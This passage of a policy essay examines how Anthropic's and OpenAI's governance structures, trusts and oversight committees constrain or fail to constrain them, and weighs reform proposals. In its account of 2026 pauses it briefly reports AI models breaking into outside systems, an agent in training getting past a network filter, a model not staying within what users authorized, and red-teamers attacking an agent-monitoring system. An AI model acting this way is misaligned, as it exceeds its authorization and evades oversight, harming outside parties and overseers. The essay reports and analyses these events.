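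The listing probably changed the override, because the old thresholds counted the votes of preferred shares, which normally become ordinary shares when a company goes public. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangement, but Libnanews does not say what they are. thezvi, who read the October filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic says employees' Class E shares vote only on "certain limited matters", which presumably include changing the trust.

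If thezvi is right, investors are no longer the main danger to the trust. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, all in shares with no general vote, so the two companies could own 28 per cent of Anthropic and have no say over the trust. But the trust exists partly to check management. The founders run the company, and the other votes they would need to change the trust belong to their employees.

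### The votes needed at Anthropic

The Class F share's 50.1 per cent of the general vote is enough for a simple majority but not for a supermajority. If an amendment needs *T* per cent of all votes and Founder LLC supports it, the proportion of Class A votes it also needs is

$$\frac{T - 50.1}{49.9}.$$

The founders can cast some of those votes themselves, because they also own about 23 per cent of the Class A shares, based on figures in Financial Express that include certain options.

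| Vote required | Class A votes needed besides Class F | Outside shareholders' votes needed if the founders' own shares also vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | none | none |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 14% |
| 75% | 50% | 35% |
| 85% | 70% | 61% |

The 75 and 85 per cent thresholds come from the 2024 charter and may no longer apply. A two-thirds rule would hardly restrain the founders, who would need only about one in seven outside votes. An 85 per cent rule would be a serious obstacle, especially since many small shareholders never vote.

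Outside shareholders hold less than 39 per cent of the votes, so they can't pass an amendment against the founders at any threshold. They might be able to pass one if the founders were deadlocked, because the Class F votes would then generally follow those of the Class A shares, about 77 per cent of which belong to outsiders. Nearly all the outsiders would have to agree to reach 75 per cent, and the board would still have to propose the amendment.

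### Who can change OpenAI's safeguards

The OpenAI Foundation's control rests on its Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval for any charter or bylaw change that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect those shares. The rule covers changes made through a merger, which closes the gap that *Avatex* exposed. A change that weakened every class equally might still not require approval.

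The Foundation must also approve changes to OpenAI's corporate governance guidelines and, with some exceptions, any new shares that carry a vote on directors. Investors therefore can't take away the Foundation's power to choose the board without its consent. Not For Private Gain raises concerns about the limited power investors do have to remove directors, which would become easier to use as the Foundation's stake shrank. If new share sales reduced that stake to 15 per cent, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 78 per cent of the other votes, down from about 90 per cent now.

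California gets the least warning about changes to the safeguards closest to decisions about models. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before certain major changes and before moving either headquarters out of the state, but this requirement doesn't cover changes to the SSC's powers. If the Foundation materially changes the committee's authority, it must give the attorney general only "advance notice", with no minimum period. Material amendments to the contract behind the committee's right of approval must reach the state "promptly", which could mean after both sides have signed.

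The agreement with California does not require a judge or the public to approve a change that both sides want. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms because its structure was hindering a stock-market listing at a reasonable valuation. California's lawsuit makes a friendly renegotiation less likely for now, but a settlement would give both sides a chance to rewrite the terms, which could become stricter or looser.

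### Ways around a lock

A company can also escape a safeguard without changing its text, most simply by moving its people and technology elsewhere. Inflection's public benefit clause stayed in its charter when most of its staff moved to Microsoft.

Licensing a model can have much the same effect as selling it. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to sell "material assets", but if it licensed its best model to a company with no comparable safeguards, it could argue that it had not sold anything. Anthropic must at least tell the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. Its 2024 charter also required five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with at least half the voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2 per cent, since a buyer can gain a great deal of influence with less than half.

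Moving work into a subsidiary would be a less effective way to avoid safeguards at OpenAI, because the Safety and Security Committee's remit includes the company's "controlled affiliates". A joint venture that OpenAI did not control would probably fall outside that remit.

A company can also move to another state, whose law may impose weaker duties. Delaware used to require every shareholder's consent to a direct conversion into another state's corporation, but since 2022 a simple majority has been enough. In 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the business judgment rule protected Tripadvisor's decision to move to Nevada, which its controlling shareholder had backed. A developer could guard against such a move by requiring in its charter that whoever holds its mission power consent to any reincorporation.

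The least visible way to weaken a safeguard is to leave a seat empty, as Anthropic's trust did for months in 2026. Trustees who are slow or can't agree on a candidate can weaken a safeguard as much as a hostile shareholder could, and no filing would show that anyone had changed it.

### Locks that preserve mistakes

A safeguard that nobody can change is also dangerous, because founders make mistakes. In his 1831 will, the Philadelphia banker Stephen Girard left most of his fortune for a school for poor, white, orphaned boys. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the city board running the school could not exclude Black pupils. Pennsylvania's courts then replaced the board with private trustees so that the school could keep following the will. The first Black pupils enrolled in 1968, after another ruling and more than a decade of litigation and protest.

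An AI developer is more likely to be wrong about the technology. A charter that banned training any model above a certain amount of computing power could become useless within a few years if researchers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less. A charter that could not be amended would also leave no one able to remove trustees who choose their own successors, even if they became careless or came under the control of one faction.

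Anthropic's lawyers took this danger seriously, calling the trust "a kind of modest experiment". KSL quotes the company's listing documents, which say that its arrangements for the loss of the Class T share "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Raising the override threshold over time was a sensible way to handle an experiment, because early errors would be easy to fix and later pressure from investors would be less likely to change the trust. It worked less well for errors that appeared late, when the most capable models would make them most harmful.

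If thezvi is right, the founders and employees can overrule trustees who go wrong. The founders' own power is much harder to correct. The trustees can't overrule them in the same way, because any charter amendment that harmed the Class F share would need the separate consent of its only holder, Founder LLC.

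## What AI developers did when mission and money conflicted

A corporate structure has constrained a company's conduct only if three things are true. First, the company gave something up by showing restraint. Second, a body or duty that the structure created, such as a trust, a nonprofit parent or the duty to balance interests, played a part in the decision. Third, a conventional company in the same position would probably have acted differently.

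In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target. Passing that test would show that a company accepts the financial cost of a pause, but it wouldn't show that the corporate form is the reason, since an ordinary company with a stubborn founder could also pass.

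The test applies to at least seven decisions that the leading developers made in 2026. In six of them the developers held something back, and in the other Anthropic dropped a promise to do so.

| Decision | Cost to the company | Who decided, as far as is known | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | None | Management and the board | Competition |
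| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other business | Dario Amodei | Founders' convictions, reputation |
| Anthropic halts some evaluations and training environments (July and August) | Several weeks of that work | Management | Liability, security |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks; its largest run waited until 28 August | Management; role of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) undisclosed | Liability, regulators, security |
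| OpenAI pauses work with tool-using models (September) | Undisclosed | As above | Regulators, security |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A release planned for October | As above | Liability, an unreliable product |
| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | Undisclosed | Meta, which has no mission body | Security, reputation |

### A dropped promise and a refused contract

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the blogger itbb, reports that one longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses passing the sirens.

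The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did not need a shareholder vote to make the change. It calls the policy voluntary and keeps a separate framework for complying with California's AI safety law, so it did not need a regulator's consent either.

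The pledge was Anthropic's most specific commitment to put safety ahead of growth, and the company's structure did not stop management from removing it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic was close to having to pause that February, so nobody can show that dropping the pledge changed its conduct. Arguably, a company is also more honest if it withdraws a promise it no longer means to keep.

In the same week, Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand that the military be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth had threatened to cancel its contract and label it a supply-chain risk, which would drive away military contractors. After Amodei refused, the government carried out both threats.

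The contract was worth less than 1 per cent of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic sued over the label, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the contract was worth. Anthropic still listed the dispute as a risk factor in its S-1 in October, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

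This is the clearest case in which a developer accepted a large cost, but it is much harder to credit its corporate structure for the decision. Neither Anthropic's trust nor the directors it elected are known to have taken part, and the business judgment rule would have protected an ordinary company's board that refused. Ordinary companies have also turned down military work. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested.

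OpenAI, which also has a mission-bound structure, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed that contract. The two companies most likely acted differently because of what the people in charge believed, although Anthropic's refusal also won it many new customers.

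### The pauses of summer and autumn

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. It described these steps in a 31 August post but did not say what they cost or mention any role for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

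Any company would have had reason to stop after its software broke into three strangers' systems. Anthropic has warned that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The journalist Andrew Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

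In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

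OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, may explain part of the pause. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with following it when Astra approached the "critical" level of hacking ability. In May, OpenAI had published a weaker document for complying with state and European law. That document omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, so fear of penalties for breaking it does not explain the pause. However, the older framework was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI restarted its largest run without having specified these safeguards, and the coalition says OpenAI was improvising them.

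OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

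Days later, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorized.

Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI more than either pause. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi a month later considered clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next ones appeared. But a conventional developer in OpenAI's position might well have shelved its model too, since business customers don't want a model that ignores its instructions and California's attorney general had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI that month.

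OpenAI has not said whether its Safety and Security Committee asked for any of this. The committee plausibly did, since it had formally delayed two models before the summer. If OpenAI published the committee's minutes, they could make the shelved release fairly good evidence that the company's structure constrains its conduct.

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Meta has no charity, trust or public-benefit duty, so a developer evidently does not need any of these to hold back a model.

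The comparison is imperfect, because Zuckerberg gave few details and his voting power protects him from shareholders who might object to a delay. A developer with dispersed owners and an ordinary charter would make a better comparison. Still, on the public evidence, none of the six acts of restraint in 2026 passes all three parts of the test.

### Where the pressure comes from

The Korea Times puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion, and thezvi puts them at roughly $800 billion. Cloud agreements account for about half of either figure. Anthropic owes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Pausing training would therefore save it little money, though it could use the idle capacity to serve customers or do safety research.

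Anthropic also rents computing from a competitor, SpaceX's AI business. Under their agreements, it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate it would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. PitchBook (2026) noted in June that the arrangement then in force had a 90-day termination clause.

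Suppliers and large customers can influence Anthropic's releases without a vote on them, because they also provide it with investment, credit and revenue. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing. Amazon has offered a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

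The listing gave Anthropic a large financial reserve. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83, for about $93.5 billion. The company itself raised almost $118 billion before fees, including the private sale but excluding shares sold by existing holders. It already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Suppose that Anthropic delays an important model by three months, and that this stops its growth for a quarter. Its revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter, so on the third quarter's figures it would lose

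$$0.45 \times \$16.8 \text{ billion} \approx \$7.6 \text{ billion}$$

of revenue in that quarter, which it could easily afford. But if investors responded by marking the shares down 5 per cent, the fall would wipe out nearly $88 billion of the $1.75 trillion that the company was worth after its first day of trading. The delay would threaten the wealth of people who own shares far more than the company's survival.

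Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. A 5 per cent fall would cost the staff almost $12 billion in total.

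Employees could also help the founders overrule the trust. NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita told NPR that a dispute over extra safety tests could unite founders and employees against the trustees.

Equity does not determine what employees think, however. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 staff at the leading laboratories signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development.

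Rivals' releases affect revenue within months. thezvi attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to Astra's impressive performance. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. If its managers believe that, they will see a long pause as a threat to the mission as well as to profits.

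### Amoral drift, and the case for mere permission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but knows that their own shares will hardly affect the outcome, so they take the money. Directors who expect such a bid pollute first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize profit.

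*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. They weakened shareholders but left power with "superstakeholders", the employees and technology partners who have a large stake in future profits and are hard to replace. The chapter's main example is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023.

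Anthropic's listing makes Hart and Zingales's argument more useful. The founders' special share blocks the kind of hostile bid they describe, in which small shareholders sell a company to a polluter that abandons its mission. The share does not limit pressure from a cloud supplier or from an engineer who holds $44 million in stock.

The events of 2026 only partly fit the theory. Dropping the pledge to pause looks like drift, but the Pentagon refusal counts against it. The pauses fit either view, because a company that cared only about profit would also want its models to stop breaking into other people's computers. The theory also describes a long-run tendency, and one year is a short time to observe it.

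Defenders of these structures can reply that the test is too strict. A public benefit corporation's balancing duty, for example, lets directors put safety first but doesn't require it. On this view, the structure works if it allows leaders who want to prioritize safety to do so, even if it never forces the rest.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that the permission to give up profit could hurt investors. They argue that both companies raise money from people who want profits and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They think this risk can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors a way to remove the trust's power.

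The reply is right about the law, but structures that only grant permission are much less valuable as a promise to the public. An ordinary board can already delay a model, so none of the pauses in 2026 needed the extra permission. The permission also protects the public only while the people who hold it want to use it.

### Why slowing alone may achieve little

If a developer leads its nearest rival by *L* months and pauses for *P* months, and the rival carries on as before, the most advanced AI in the world arrives later by at most

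$$\min(P, L) \text{ months.}$$

A pause slows the field only if the company pausing is in the lead, which gives Anthropic's February policy some logic. A developer that is two months ahead and pauses for six months delays the frontier by two months and ends up four months behind.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each does better individually by refusing. American developers and officials also fear handing the lead to China. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic similarly argued in a June report that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

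The formula leaves out how the rival responds to a pause. The rival may speed up if customers and researchers move to it, or it may follow the example and slow down, particularly if the developer publishes what it found. The formula also leaves out accidents with the developer's own models, which a pause prevents whatever anyone else does. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests in late June, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened, even with every other laboratory working at full speed.

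The dilemma therefore gives a developer a good reason not to halt all development for a year on its own, but only a weak reason to skip three months of tests on one dangerous model.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others, and thezvi finds the same limit in Anthropic's prospectus.

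The chief executive of the company with the most elaborate safety structure in the industry thinks that development is going too fast, but he does not offer to slow it alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken a similar position in June, when it said that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. If both companies are right, no trust or charter could have solved the problem, because each binds only one developer.

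### The pledge on listing day

At the Nasdaq on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. He did not make the promise depend on what rivals do. The promise is compatible with thezvi's reading of the prospectus only if it means holding back individual models until they pass their tests, rather than slowing development as a whole.

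A pledge made in a speech creates no new duty for the directors. Shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements, but American courts often treat broad promises like this one as too vague to support a claim. The pledge also does not specify who must have confidence in a model, or on what evidence, which outsiders would need to know to tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

Amodei clarified what he meant in a CNBC interview the same day. He compared AI's acceleration to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and said Anthropic might drive at 90 and use the surplus to build its models properly. By that comparison, pacing still means going 50% faster than before.

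METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Faster development can still be careful, but outsiders cannot observe the even faster pace that Anthropic says it is forgoing.

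OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one reason, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026). The delay spares OpenAI some of the pressure from public investors for now, though doubts about safety would also have made its shares harder to sell.

Anthropic is not known to have delayed a model since its shares began trading, and there is no public sign that the trust or its directors have asked it to. In late November, Nolan (2026) described the company in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* as losing allies in the AI safety movement that had helped create it.

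## Proposed designs for governing AI developers

Outsiders cannot tell what part OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's trust played in the pauses of 2026, and the members of those bodies may not have known enough to intervene. Many reformers therefore start by trying to improve the information overseers get. Others want to change who can enforce a developer's promises, who gains from its success, or who controls it.

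### Staff and auditors for the overseers

Not For Private Gain proposes giving the part-time directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) their own staff. It calls on OpenAI to publish specific figures for the money, people and technology it gives the committee, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. It also recommends that the nonprofit appoint an independent chief executive who knows how to oversee the company as well as give away money.

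An oversight office of 30 people could read incident reports, attend release meetings and brief the committee before each decision. At $1 million a person, it would cost the OpenAI Foundation $30 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the value of its interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025. Separate lawyers would be most useful when the Foundation negotiates with the company, for instance over the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. Such an office would be harder for Anthropic's trust to fund, because the trust's single share earns nothing.

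The weakness of this proposal is that the office would work for the Foundation's directors. Most of them also sit on the company's board, so they would be hiring people to check decisions they had helped to make.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that AI developers set up internal audit teams like those at banks and other large companies. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board rather than to senior management. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, and risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. The auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and tell the board what they find.

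In the earlier example of a profitable model that needs three more months of testing, an auditor would check whether the tests could have detected the danger, whether anyone had cut them short, and whether the board had heard about the failures. She would not repeat the tests herself. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could go to the auditors. When OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests in late June 2026, an auditor who answered to the SSC could have taken the warning directly to it.

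*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) develops the idea into four choices that a company has to make:

- **Scope.** Auditors can look beyond the tests of a single model to how the company manages risk as a whole.
- **Access.** The less technical information auditors see, the less a board can rely on their conclusions.
- **Sourcing.** Employees are less likely to leak secrets, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent, but using one means letting more people see sensitive material.
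- **Frequency.** An annual audit would miss several model releases, while constant auditing would slow everyone down.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors are good enough to spot bad practice. Capture is probably the most serious problem, because managers can influence the auditors' budgets and promotions. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the trust or the SSC hire and dismiss the chief auditor. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that governing a company through its internal organization can also lead to "formalistic compliance", and recommends combining it with more targeted rules, such as controls on cloud computing.

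### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depended on their findings.

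Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That seems to break the letter's condition about other business.

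Anthropic's agreement with the nonprofit METR is much closer to what the letter asked for. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

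Ten days before this announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations. The details below come mainly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

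| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers one training run at first |
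| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A more important gap, thezvi notes, is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own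 safety commitments.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where to direct their questions.

Outsiders with good access find things that staff miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Investigators also need time. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent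 at all* (2026).

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence and power, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and regulators can order it to change. METR's main power is to publish its findings. It would have more influence if it also reported to someone who could act on them, such as Anthropic's trust or the directors the trust elects.

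### Making promises enforceable

One way to enforce a mission is to let outsiders sue. Many American states based their benefit corporation statutes on a model law that the lawyer William Clark drafted for B Lab. Under the model law, a company's charter or bylaws can name people besides shareholders and directors who can bring a claim over its public benefit. Delaware's statute has no such provision, but a Delaware developer could give a safety organization a right to sue by contract, much as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's independent board.

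With such a right, a rival or a campaign group could obtain secrets or delay products, and judges are badly placed to decide whether a model is safe. A narrower right would avoid most of these problems by letting the organization sue only if the company skipped a promised step, such as an outside test before release. The judge would then not have to assess the model.

Publishing Anthropic's trust and voting agreements, as loops wants, would have far fewer drawbacks, because agreements about who elects directors should contain few technical secrets. Shareholders and journalists could then check whether the trustees had the powers Anthropic describes, though publication would not give anyone a new right to enforce the agreements.

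#### A voluntary accord and a state law

In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee gives the auditor someone other than management to report to, which would be an improvement at a company whose board has no safety committee. However, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

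The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to drop a stronger promise, Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but thezvi noticed that it did not mention the pledge.

Illinois's audit law binds large developers from 2028, whether or not they signed the accord. A developer cannot withdraw from it or negotiate its own terms, and a new owner would inherit the duty. The drawback is that developers will release many more models before then. The effect of any audit law also depends on the standard the auditors apply. If they only check whether a company follows its own policy, the company can pass by writing a weaker one. OpenAI's older safety policy commits it to working with outside evaluators, but its compliance document of May 2026 says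 only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

#### Private regulators with a public licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes giving developers legal protection in exchange for accepting supervision. A legislature would let the government authorize and oversee private governance bodies, each of which would publish technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose to join one and submit to its checks. People harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could then not sue the developer. The body could revoke this protection if the developer broke its standards.

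If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the developer turned out to have skipped required tests, the private body could revoke its protection, exposing the developer to lawsuits over its customers' misuse. For a company with billions of users, that could be a much bigger threat than a fine.

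Ball argues that competition between these bodies would produce better methods than a single regulator could, and that states could adopt the scheme without creating conflicting rules. But developers would choose their own supervisor, so a body that wanted more members would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose products they rated were paying them. The government could shut out a lax body, but it might notice the problem only after an accident.

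Ball also expects AI to do much of the work by writing tests and monitoring compliance automatically. The trouble investigators had with their AI assistants after the Hugging Face attack suggests that this part of the plan is not ready. The plan would also leave victims worse off, because the hospital would lose a claim it might otherwise have had, even if the certified developer had been careless in ways the standards did not cover.

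### Changing what people gain

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit. A developer would sign a binding contract years in advance, while such profits still seemed unlikely and the promise cost it little.

The amount depends on the company's annual profit as a share of the world's total economic output. In the paper's illustrative scale, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It owes 1 per cent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of any between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion and a developer earns $2.4 trillion, it owes, in billions of dollars,

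$$0.01 \times (1{,}200 - 120) + 0.20 \times (2{,}400 - 1{,}200) = 250.8.$$

That is about 10 per cent of its profit. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, would owe nothing.

It is hard to see who could make a developer that earned 2 per cent of world output pay. It could move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed the clause, or spend them on more computing so that there was no profit to share. The clause would also do little for safety before the developer made such profits, because the prospect of keeping about 90 per cent of $2.4 trillion would still give it a strong incentive to hurry.

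Paying executives for safety would affect their decisions sooner. Microsoft said in 2024, after serious security failures, that it would base part of its top executives' bonuses on their work on cybersecurity. In a 2022 paper on bonuses tied to environmental and social targets, Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that companies choose narrow measures that outsiders can't check, so executives can collect the bonus while neglecting whatever nobody measures. A bonus for having few safety incidents could also discourage managers from reporting them. At Anthropic the sums would hardly matter, since the seven founders' stakes averaged more than $20 billion at the offer price.

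OpenAI abolished its cap on investors' returns. Restoring it would give investors less reason to gamble on an enormous payoff, but those who already own ordinary shares would have to give up part of the shares' value. A developer could more easily cap returns on a new class of shares, if anyone would buy them while rivals offered uncapped returns.

### Changing who is in control

Employees could elect some directors. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must reserve half of their supervisory board seats for employee representatives, though the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties. AI developers' staff often understand the risks better than outside directors. But many employees are also rich shareholders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees helped to defeat the board that had dismissed Altman, so staff might well elect directors who favour growth.

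Another possibility is to let the public help choose an AI model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to suggest some. The resulting principles emphasized objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's own did, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The paper argues that public institutions, not companies, should have the authority to set such principles.

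A similar panel could elect one or two directors. Its members would need time and independent advice to judge the candidates. If the company ran the panel, it could influence the choice by deciding what information the members received.

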